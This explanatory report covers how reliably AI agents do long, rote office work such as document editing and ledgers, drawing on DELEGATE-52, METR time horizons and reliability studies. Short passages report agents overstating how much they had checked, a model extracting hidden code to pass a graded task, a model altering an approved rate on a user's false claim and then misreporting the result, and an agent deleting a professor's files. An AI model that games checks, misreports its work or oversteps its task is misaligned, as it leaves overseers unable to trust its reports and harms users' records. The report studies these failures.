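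Even when a program runs the procedure, any step in which a model has to read something keeps the model's error rate. Suppose a program loops through 10,000 invoices and adds up amounts that a model reads with 99.9% accuracy. The addition will be perfect and no invoice will be missing, but on average ten amounts will be wrong, and the total will almost certainly be wrong too. XFlow's checks would not catch a 1,200 misread as 7,200 because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, they test the form of an output and not whether it is true.

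The program could also have the model read each invoice repeatedly until one amount has two more votes than any other. This would take about two readings per invoice on average and, if the errors were independent, would raise the chance of getting all 10,000 amounts right from almost zero to 99%. But the errors would not be independent on a faded invoice where the 1 looks like a 7. Every reading might return 7,200 instead of 1,200, and the program would need another source, such as the purchase order, to detect the mistake.

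## Simulated office work on real documents

An office can catch a misread invoice by checking it against the purchase order, which records the amount separately. Most documents that an office edits have no such second record, and paying experts to write a correct version of every edit to grade a model would be expensive. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided that expense in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by having models make a change and then reverse it, so that the result could be compared with the original document.

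DELEGATE-52, a benchmark Microsoft Research published in April 2026, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystallography files and sheet music. It has 310 work environments, about six for each kind of document. Each environment contains a real plain-text document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten pairs of edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edits don't require, such as other papers in a shared folder.

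### Splitting a ledger and merging it back

One environment uses a ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit. In one pair of edits, the model must first split the ledger into separate files by expense category and then merge those files into a single ledger in date order. If it does both correctly, it ends up with the original ledger. In other pairs, the model must split the same ledger by who received a reimbursement, convert the amounts to euros, or rewrite it in the format of another accounting program.

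If the model drops a train fare while splitting the ledger, the merged version will lack that fare, and the next pair of edits will start from the incomplete ledger. The researchers chained ten pairs in this way, for 20 interactions. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs, so some edits were used more than once.

Each interaction was a new session in which the model received the current files and one instruction. It never saw its earlier replies, so it could imitate its own mistakes only if they were still in the document.

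The edits are close to rote work, like putting entries in date order, but deciding which category an expense belongs to sometimes requires judgement. The researchers also left out edits that a short program could easily do, such as sorting a spreadsheet. An office's most routine jobs may therefore go better than the benchmark suggests.

### How the score works

For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a parser, a program that turns the text into a structured list of its parts, and a formula for comparing two such lists. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. An ordinary text comparison would penalise the switch to kilograms and barely penalise the change to 800 g. The researchers checked each formula by deleting parts of a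 document. With a tenth of the parts missing, for example, the score could not be higher than 90%.

They also had GPT 5.4 judge how closely two versions matched in meaning. On documents of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores. Model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors. An office that asks a second model to compare two versions of a file could have the same problem.

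### What was left after 20 interactions

All 19 models damaged the documents, and on average half of the score was gone by the end. The three best models lost about a quarter. The table shows average scores for six of the 19, and how many of their runs included at least one pair of edits that cost ten points or more:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one pair |
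|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one pair of edits but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short trial would not have shown this difference.

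Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work on a kind of document if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level on 11 of the 52 kinds. Python code was the only kind on which most models reached it (17 of 19), perhaps because developers can check code automatically and so train models on it more easily. In a small trial with photographs, the best of nine image models scored about 30%, far worse than in the text tests.

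GPT 5.2 did better on repetitive, number-heavy documents than on prose. In single pairs of edits, it averaged 97.3% on science and engineering files, 91.5% on structured records such as ledgers, and 89.9% on everyday documents such as recipes. Repetition made models less accurate in the copying tests, but a ledger has dates and names that mark the model's place. Edits that required one kind of operation, such as sorting, also averaged higher (94.0%) than edits that combined five (82.6%).

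The damage slowed as the chains went on but didn't stop. GPT 5.4's score was 71.5% after ten pairs of edits. It would have been 56% if the model had kept losing content at the rate of the first pair. Over a longer chain of 100 interactions, the score fell to 58.7%.

Repetition probably explains part of the slowdown. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 kept about 87% of a document after making and reversing the same edit ten times, compared with 67% when the edits varied. That is encouraging for an office that wants one change made repeatedly. But the model edited the same document each time, and when a job applies one change to thousands of different files, any of them may present a new difficulty.

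### A few bad edits did most of the damage

Few documents deteriorated gradually, although the averages suggest that they did. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a pair of edits that lowers a document's score by at least ten points. These failures caused between 81% and 97% of all losses, depending on the model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost an average of 19.2 points per run to critical failures and only 3.0 to smaller errors. Critical failures occurred in 38% of its runs, so those runs must have lost an average of about 50 points to them. Its score of 80.9% is therefore an average of many documents that were mostly intact and some that were about half ruined.

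The hazard rate fell as the runs went on. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 6.5% of first pairs. If that rate had held, nearly half its runs would have had one by the end. Repetition may explain this too, because a model that has managed an edit once will probably manage it again. Easier documents are also more likely to get through the early edits unharmed.

The better models made fewer errors, but a larger share of them were hard to notice. Missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss in the weakest models but only 22% to 27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, where the rest came from content that was still there but wrong. Counting a ledger's rows can reveal a missing entry, but not a changed amount.

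### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting five long documents, including a ledger and a calendar, down to six sizes. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on versions of about 1,000 tokens, 79.0% at 4,000 and 59.9% at 10,000, which is only about a thousand lines of a ledger. With only five documents, the individual scores are noisy, but the decline is too large to dismiss.

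The researchers say that length and the number of interactions compound each other. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered scores by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. But the effect grew fivefold while the interactions grew tenfold, so losses adding up from one interaction to the next are enough to explain it.

They tested the effects of irrelevant files and of tools on four OpenAI models. These are the scores after 20 interactions:

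| Model | Main test | Without irrelevant files | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 74.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 67.0% | 52.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% |

Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions, but by more than six points by the end. An office can easily get this benefit by giving the model only the files it needs.

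More surprisingly, the models scored about six points lower on average when they had tools. They could read, write and delete files and run Python, so in principle they could have changed a few lines and left the rest alone. They also had an advantage over the models in the main test, because they saw only the names of the irrelevant files unless they opened them, and they opened between 7% and 22%.

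In practice, the models often wrote out files by hand instead of editing them with code, which would have protected the document. GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%. Laban explains in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that models can't yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many file formats, so they fall back on rewriting whole files. Laban recommends giving them narrow, purpose-built tools, such as a function for moving an entry within a ledger file. The harness was also basic, and the researchers don't present it as the best available.

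### Whether undoing edits resembles office work

Bookkeepers don't split a ledger and merge it again to get work done. Laban responds in VentureBeat that the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can press "undo". The model receives each instruction in a new session, with no sign of whether it is the first or second half of a pair, and merging several files into one ledger is an ordinary task in its own right.

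That justifies the individual edits more than it justifies chaining them together. Restructuring a whole document 20 times in a row is a harsher test than most office work, in which a typical edit changes a few lines. A model that rewrites the entire file each time could also damage any line at each of the 20 steps.

The test is also too lenient in some ways. Suppose the model files a hotel bill under office supplies but copies the entry correctly. When it merges the files by date, the bill returns to its proper place and the score is perfect, although the person who asked for the split received a wrong file. A model that does only part of an edit also has less to reverse. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits and found that models attempted nearly all of them but only partly completed 16.7%. They acknowledge that this may inflate the scores.

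A test that runs in one direction can catch errors of omission like these. *EditPropBench* (2026) changes a fact in a scientific manuscript and checks whether the model also updates the statements that depend on it. Even the best system missed about 30% of the hardest statements to update, those where the dependence was only implicit. In an office, a model might make the same error by correcting a sales figure in a table but leaving "our best quarter yet" in the text below when it is no longer true.

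### What a score of 75% means to a user

A score of 75% is an average over many documents, each marked down for missing, altered and misplaced parts according to weights that the researchers chose. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong, or that the document is usable three times out of four. An accountant might reject a ledger that scored 99% because one amount was wrong, while a cook could happily use a recipe that was missing its tips.

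Even the standard for readiness is lenient for work that must be exact. A ledger of 100 entries could lose two and still score 98%, but if it were a running account, the closing balance would almost certainly be wrong.

In May 2026, after the paper had attracted wide attention, Microsoft published a clarification titled *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% overall, but less than 1% for Python. It adds that the score doesn't measure whether a model completed the task or whether a user would be satisfied. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing models and working conditions than for predicting how many errors a particular office will find in its files.

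### What a check between edits could do

Nobody checked the documents between interactions. In its clarification, Microsoft says production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, software that coordinates the steps, and tools made for particular kinds of document. This is plausible, but the clarification includes no measurements of how much they help.

The benchmark's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a check could help. If a check had caught every critical failure and the model had then redone the edit without one, the remaining errors would have lowered the score by about 3 points per run for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 4 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 6 for GPT 5.4, instead of by 19 to 29. Because a few bad edits caused most of the damage, even a check that caught only large errors would be worth having. It would have to come after each edit, since a single check at the end would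 find the damage only after later edits had built on it.

In real work, the checker has no correct version to compare the output with. After a model splits a ledger by category, a program can confirm that the files together contain the same number of entries as the original and add up to the same total. That would expose a dropped entry or a changed amount, but not a changed date or a hotel bill in the wrong file.

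Having a model reread its own work is less promising. In tests of document formatting, *What to Format and How* (2026) found that models re-evaluating their own output did no better or slightly worse, because they mistook correct formatting for errors and changed it. Retrying only the failed tool calls helped some models a little. Agents may also misreport how much they have checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 87 of 128 incomplete reviews by Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable, the agent overstated how much it had reviewed.

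A false alarm from a person can also do damage. In a simulated case from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a finance worker wrongly told GPT-5.6 Sol that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. The company's records listed 0.92 as the approved rate. The model had a second agent change the file anyway, verified that the change had gone through, and reported that the file now matched live data.

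Ordinary software can limit the damage by restricting what an edit can change. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that finds the exact place for a code edit, verifies it, and leaves the code unchanged if the location is uncertain. The program silently misapplied one edit in 8,320 trials. *RevGuard* (2026) restricts a model to specified parts of a document, so a request to correct one paragraph can't alter another. Neither method can determine whether the new text is true, and such restrictions help less with a task like splitting a ledger, where every line has to move.

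Office files also contain things a reader doesn't see on the page. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of complex document editing, found that agents broke formulas, lost track of hidden sheets and, most often, accepted output that looked right without checking the underlying contents. If an agent replaces a spreadsheet formula with a fixed number, the total can be correct at first but wrong once the figures it depends on change.

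An error found by a check can be undone only if an earlier version of the document still exists. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that a Claude agent had deleted a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus. Renumbering pages is about as routine as office work gets, yet the agent's worst mistake was unrelated to the numbering. Keeping a copy that the agent cannot reach would protect against this kind of loss with almost no effort.

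### Newer models and messier offices

The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and later ones may do much better. The tested version of GPT 4o scored 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Laban expects models to reach near-perfect scores soon if that pace continues, but notes that real companies have far more files than the benchmark and many unusual formats.

ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released on November 24, 2026, gives agents short, everyday requests in realistic workspaces full of emails, receipts, spreadsheets and PDFs. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents built on the leading models failed to fully complete about four in ten tasks. According to *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026), the test comprised 53,100 runs across 12 models, 100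 tasks and five harnesses. Agents met the correctness requirements in 26,151 of those runs, or 49%.

These figures can't be compared with the DELEGATE-52 scores. ShellBench gives no partial credit and its instructions are brief, so an agent can fail by misunderstanding the request as well as by carrying it out badly. DELEGATE-52 gives precise instructions and partial credit, but the model's mistakes carry over through 20 interactions.

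## Agent trials: success by task length and across repeated runs

A running sum has one step per word, so its length is easy to state. Debugging a program has no fixed number of steps, and an agent may make 30 tool calls in one run and 200 in the next. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate.

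### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its next task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

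An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^β)

where t is the task's length, T is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its professionals started each task with no prior context. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project.

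### The latest figures

| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

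The first four estimates date from before March 2026, when METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. They also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The intervals at the bottom of the table are wide because there are few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. A strong agent fails so few tasks that a few results determine where its success curve crosses 50%. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take even the Opus 4.6 figure literally.

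In June, METR (2026) ran a later model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. This is a concern for employers who rely on automatic checks, because an agent can learn to pass a check without doing the work.

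On November 20, 2026, METR published a new round of measurements with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same models did worse on work that requires judgement, though this matters less for rote procedures. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful.

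Time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. A forum post by tdko gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. Participants in another forum discussion, *METR Time Horizons*, noticed the 50% figures growing faster than the 80% figures, and some suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

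Companies' records of their own work suggest even shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses reports from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of research task that their agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when the same models are compared, and METR never measured the 26.7 hours directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Even so, the gap is large enough that a METR horizon is a poor guide to what an agent will finish unaided inside a company.

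Success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) summarises figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed at 21% of checks on training runs, the most routine of these jobs, and at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

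### Why length and difficulty are hard to separate

METR's definition of a task leaves out most rote work. METR would count solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems are independent and many people could share them. By the same reasoning, copying 10,000 addresses is a task of a few seconds done 10,000 times. An agent with a one-week horizon has shown that it can complete some difficult week-long projects, but not that it can enter data for a week without a mistake.

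METR's longer tasks usually have more steps and harder ones. In one task that METR considers typical, an engineer debugs a complex system and each repair reveals another fault. When an agent fails at such a task, the result doesn't show whether it slipped on one of many easy steps or reached a step it could not do.

Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a method that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. If length alone caused failure, half-hour tasks should have been much harder than two-minute ones. The result also means that a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

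The time a task takes a person predicted success well across METR's whole set of tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite other research in which it predicted success poorly on a broad range of economically useful tasks. Human time may be an especially poor predictor for office work. For example, a person needs a long time to total 5,000 receipts, but a short program can do it in less than a second.

### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

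In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, so that it is as likely to fail in the first minute of a task as in the last. This is the compounding formula pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50% horizon, then

success rate = 2^(−t/T)

and success halves with every further T of task length.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use to study how long machines and patients survive. It adds a shape parameter k:

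success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. The risk of failure rises as the task goes on if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for people. Hamilton interprets this to mean that a person who gets through the first few minutes has usually understood the task and rarely fails later, while a model continues to make random errors. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their k values were no closer to the human one.

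Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he points out that a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well as one without it, so a better fit alone would be weak evidence. He was persuaded because the parameter's value was clearly below 1 for every model, and he puts it at about 0.6 for most of them.

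The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a great deal far from it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the curves give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 4.5 hours | 9 minutes | 9% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 20% |

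Under a constant hazard, a 50% horizon (T) of 16 hours implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, because 2^(−t/T) equals 0.99 when t/T is 0.0145. With shape 0.6, t/T is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or 0.00086, which gives a 99% horizon of 50 seconds. If the 50% horizon were 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes under a constant hazard and 2 minutes with shape 0.6.

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate therefore means that a model succeeds more often on very long tasks than a constant rate would predict, but less often on short ones, which matters when those have to be right. GPT-5's original figures fit a falling rate better than a constant one. Its 50% horizon was 137 minutes, from which a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a falling rate with a shape parameter of 0.6 predicts 21 minutes. METR's own curve gave 25 minutes.

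METR's data don't show whether an agent becomes more dependable as it works, because they record how long each task takes a person and whether the agent succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. If an agent cannot do some tasks at all, it will fail even the short ones, and success will then fall slowly with length among the tasks it can do.

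*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) followed agents step by step within a run and reports that the hazard rate rises, with performance sometimes collapsing within 16 steps that the agent chose for itself. This result and Hamilton's falling rate can both be true, because Hamilton's comes from comparing different tasks. The risk within a run matters more for a single long procedure, so an employer should not count on the rate falling.

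### Why the data cannot settle the 99% figure

Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve on 14 language models. Each curve fit seven of the models better, and a combined analysis slightly favored the logistic. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve predicts a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic does. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because its explanation of failure seems more plausible, but he considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

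More of the same data would not help much to distinguish the curves, because they disagree most about short tasks that agents almost always complete. A test would have to count very rare failures. Hamilton estimates that this could take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably independent of one another, and METR has 228. Running the same task thousands of times would measure the agent's reliability on that task without showing how reliability changes with length.

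METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and reliable human timings for those are hard to get. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result: if one task in a hundred had a broken scoring program that rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch begins at two minutes, close to where the 99% horizon might lie, so a smooth curve fitted to the whole set of tasks may be wrong there.

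### The hardest step

Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, explains METR's curve without any accumulation of errors. A longer task has more parts, so it is more likely to include an especially hard one, and the agent fails if that part is beyond it. In Hilton's simplified version, the task draws a number of random values in proportion to its length, and the model draws a number in proportion to its ability. The model succeeds if it holds the highest value of all. Since every draw is equally likely to be the highest, its chance of success is

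model's draws / (model's draws + task's draws)

which is METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1. In METR's early data, β was between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 models, and a little below 1 for most of them. Hilton expected values slightly below 1, because errors in the human timings would flatten the curve.

Ord likes the idea that parts of a task differ in difficulty, but finds it more natural to assume that an agent must pass every part in turn, each with its own chance of failure. Hilton agrees that the number of parts and their difficulty probably both matter, and doubts that the data can separate their effects.

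The two explanations have opposite implications for delegating rote work. A long procedure made entirely of easy steps should be much safer to delegate than its length suggests if failures come mainly from the hardest part, but it is the worst case if they come from accumulated slips. Even a fully specified procedure can contain hard steps, though, such as the few Checker Jumping moves where voting failed.

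### Succeeding every time and succeeding at least once

An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. To find out, researchers measure pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the share on which all k succeed. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works. For an employer who runs a payroll every month and checks little of it, the relevant measure is pass^k.

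Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs. If each attempt at every task has an independent 80% chance of success, the agent will succeed at least once in five attempts on 99.97% of tasks, and in all five on 33%. If it always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, both figures will be 80%.

Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on the retail tasks of tau-bench, the customer service simulation that introduced pass^k. GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only 25% of tasks. If every attempt had had an independent 61% chance of success, that second figure would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very dependable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

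METR's data show the same thing. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates on METR's fitted curves, about 60% of the sets would have been unanimous.

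More recent agents behave similarly. *Unsatz* (November 2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, ran DeepSeek and Gemini agents three times on each of 80 problems and found correlations of 0.66 and 0.69 between outcomes on the same problem. At that level of correlation, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed in both of two runs on about 42% of problems, compared with 25% if its runs were independent. Overall scores still varied between rounds. A Claude agent given 20 problems solved 9, 8 and 12 of them in its three rounds, so a company comparing agents after one round could easily have misjudged it.

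An employer who has seen an agent complete a task several times therefore has good reason to expect it to complete the same task again. But next month's ledger is a different task, and it may contain a supplier or currency that makes the agent fail every time.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent's reliability needs its own measures. They borrowed four ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and turned them into 12 measures that range from 0 to 1. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. (The original airline set has 50 tasks, but 24 contain errors.)

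Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, renamed fields and changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. The ranges below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, as it stood in November 2026:

| Property | Selected measure | Range across 15 agents |
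|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Consistency | Same actions in the same order | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Predictability | Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 to 0.99 |

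For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. At the best average, 0.87, the runs disagreed on about 14% to 20% of tasks. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed, and the researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

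The predictability scores are the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to check only the results an agent is unsure about. The table gives the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent, which got 80.0% of tasks right, scored 0.54. Recent models' stated confidence matches their overall success rate more closely than that of earlier models, but it is not consistently better at distinguishing the tasks they completed from the ones they failed.

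Agents handled tool failures well but reworded requests less well. An office can reduce this risk by reusing the exact instructions it tested. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to do a task and so varies more from run to run. That flexibility has little value in a procedure that an auditor expects to follow the same order each month.

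Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. They conclude that two years of rapid progress brought small gains in reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

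That conclusion depends partly on how the score works. An agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent, and the least accurate agent on the dashboard scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than most of the others. For delegated work, pass^k is more informative because an agent gets credit only for being right every time. The individual measures still help locate weaknesses. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting them separately and setting a minimum for each before testing.

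The study used one harness for each benchmark and set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, so agents with ordinary settings may vary more. The newest models it tested predate those of late 2026. On GAIA, agents could reach the answers in a neighbouring file or on public websites, but the researchers closed those routes before publishing their final results.

### How much the kind of work matters

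Khanal, Tao and Zhou's study gives more direct evidence about document work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them evenly among four lengths, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses. Of 23,760 planned runs, 23,392 finished. The researchers gave partial credit for completed parts of a task:

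| Kind of work | Shortest tasks | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Scores for software engineering fell by half as tasks got longer, while scores for document processing barely changed. The document tasks included converting a table between formats and merging several tables that had different date formats and duplicate rows, which is close to rote office work. The time a person would need may matter less for these tasks because an agent can write one program that handles any number of rows.

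But the document scores were already low for the shortest tasks, so the fact that they stayed flat doesn't show that the agents were reliable. A score of 0.71 means nearly three-tenths of the work, by the researchers' weighting, was missing or wrong. The longest document tasks also required judgement, because the agent had to reconcile five technical specifications. The researchers estimated most of the human times themselves. The open-weight models of early 2026 were also weaker than the best models at the end of the year.

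One of the two harnesses gave agents a memory of earlier events in the run. This memory did not improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, and it lowered some of them. An agent's own notes can repeat its mistakes and take up room in its context, unlike the correct counts that Serval's program supplied.

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect when an agent loses its way, which they call a meltdown. Their software flags a meltdown when the mix of tools in the last five calls suddenly becomes more varied. By this measure, the strongest models melted down most often, in up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to the models' more ambitious plans. But a capable agent may have good reasons to switch tools, and the software will never flag an agent that repeats the same useless call. In a rote procedure, where the right sequence of calls is known in advance, a program can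 check each call against that sequence and stop the agent at the first deviation.

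## Bookkeeping: evidence from ledgers, month-end closes and tax returns

Double-entry bookkeeping had a built-in check long before computers. Bookkeepers record every transaction in at least two accounts, with debits equal to credits. A company that pays $600 to repair a machine debits its repairs account and credits its cash account. If the bookkeeper records only one side, the books won't balance, because total debits must equal total credits. Most accounting software won't save a one-sided entry.

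At the end of each month, the bookkeeper closes the books. Part of the close is reconciliation, which means comparing an account with a separate record of the same money, such as the bank statement for cash. PyStatsV1's *Business Chapter 6*, a programming tutorial, matches entries in the two by transaction number where possible and otherwise by amount, date and description. A bank fee that nobody entered in the books then shows up as an exception. The close also includes accruals, which are entries for costs incurred but not yet recorded, often because no bill has arrived. The closing balances become the next month's opening balances.

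### What double entry catches and misses

The two checks catch different mistakes. For the $600 repair, they work like this:

| Mistake | Debits and credits differ? | Cash differs from the bank statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Recording only the debit | Yes | Yes |
| Writing $660 on both sides | No | Yes |
| Entering the payment twice | No | Yes |
| Debiting equipment instead of repairs | No | No |
| Leaving out another repair that the company hasn't paid for yet | No | No |

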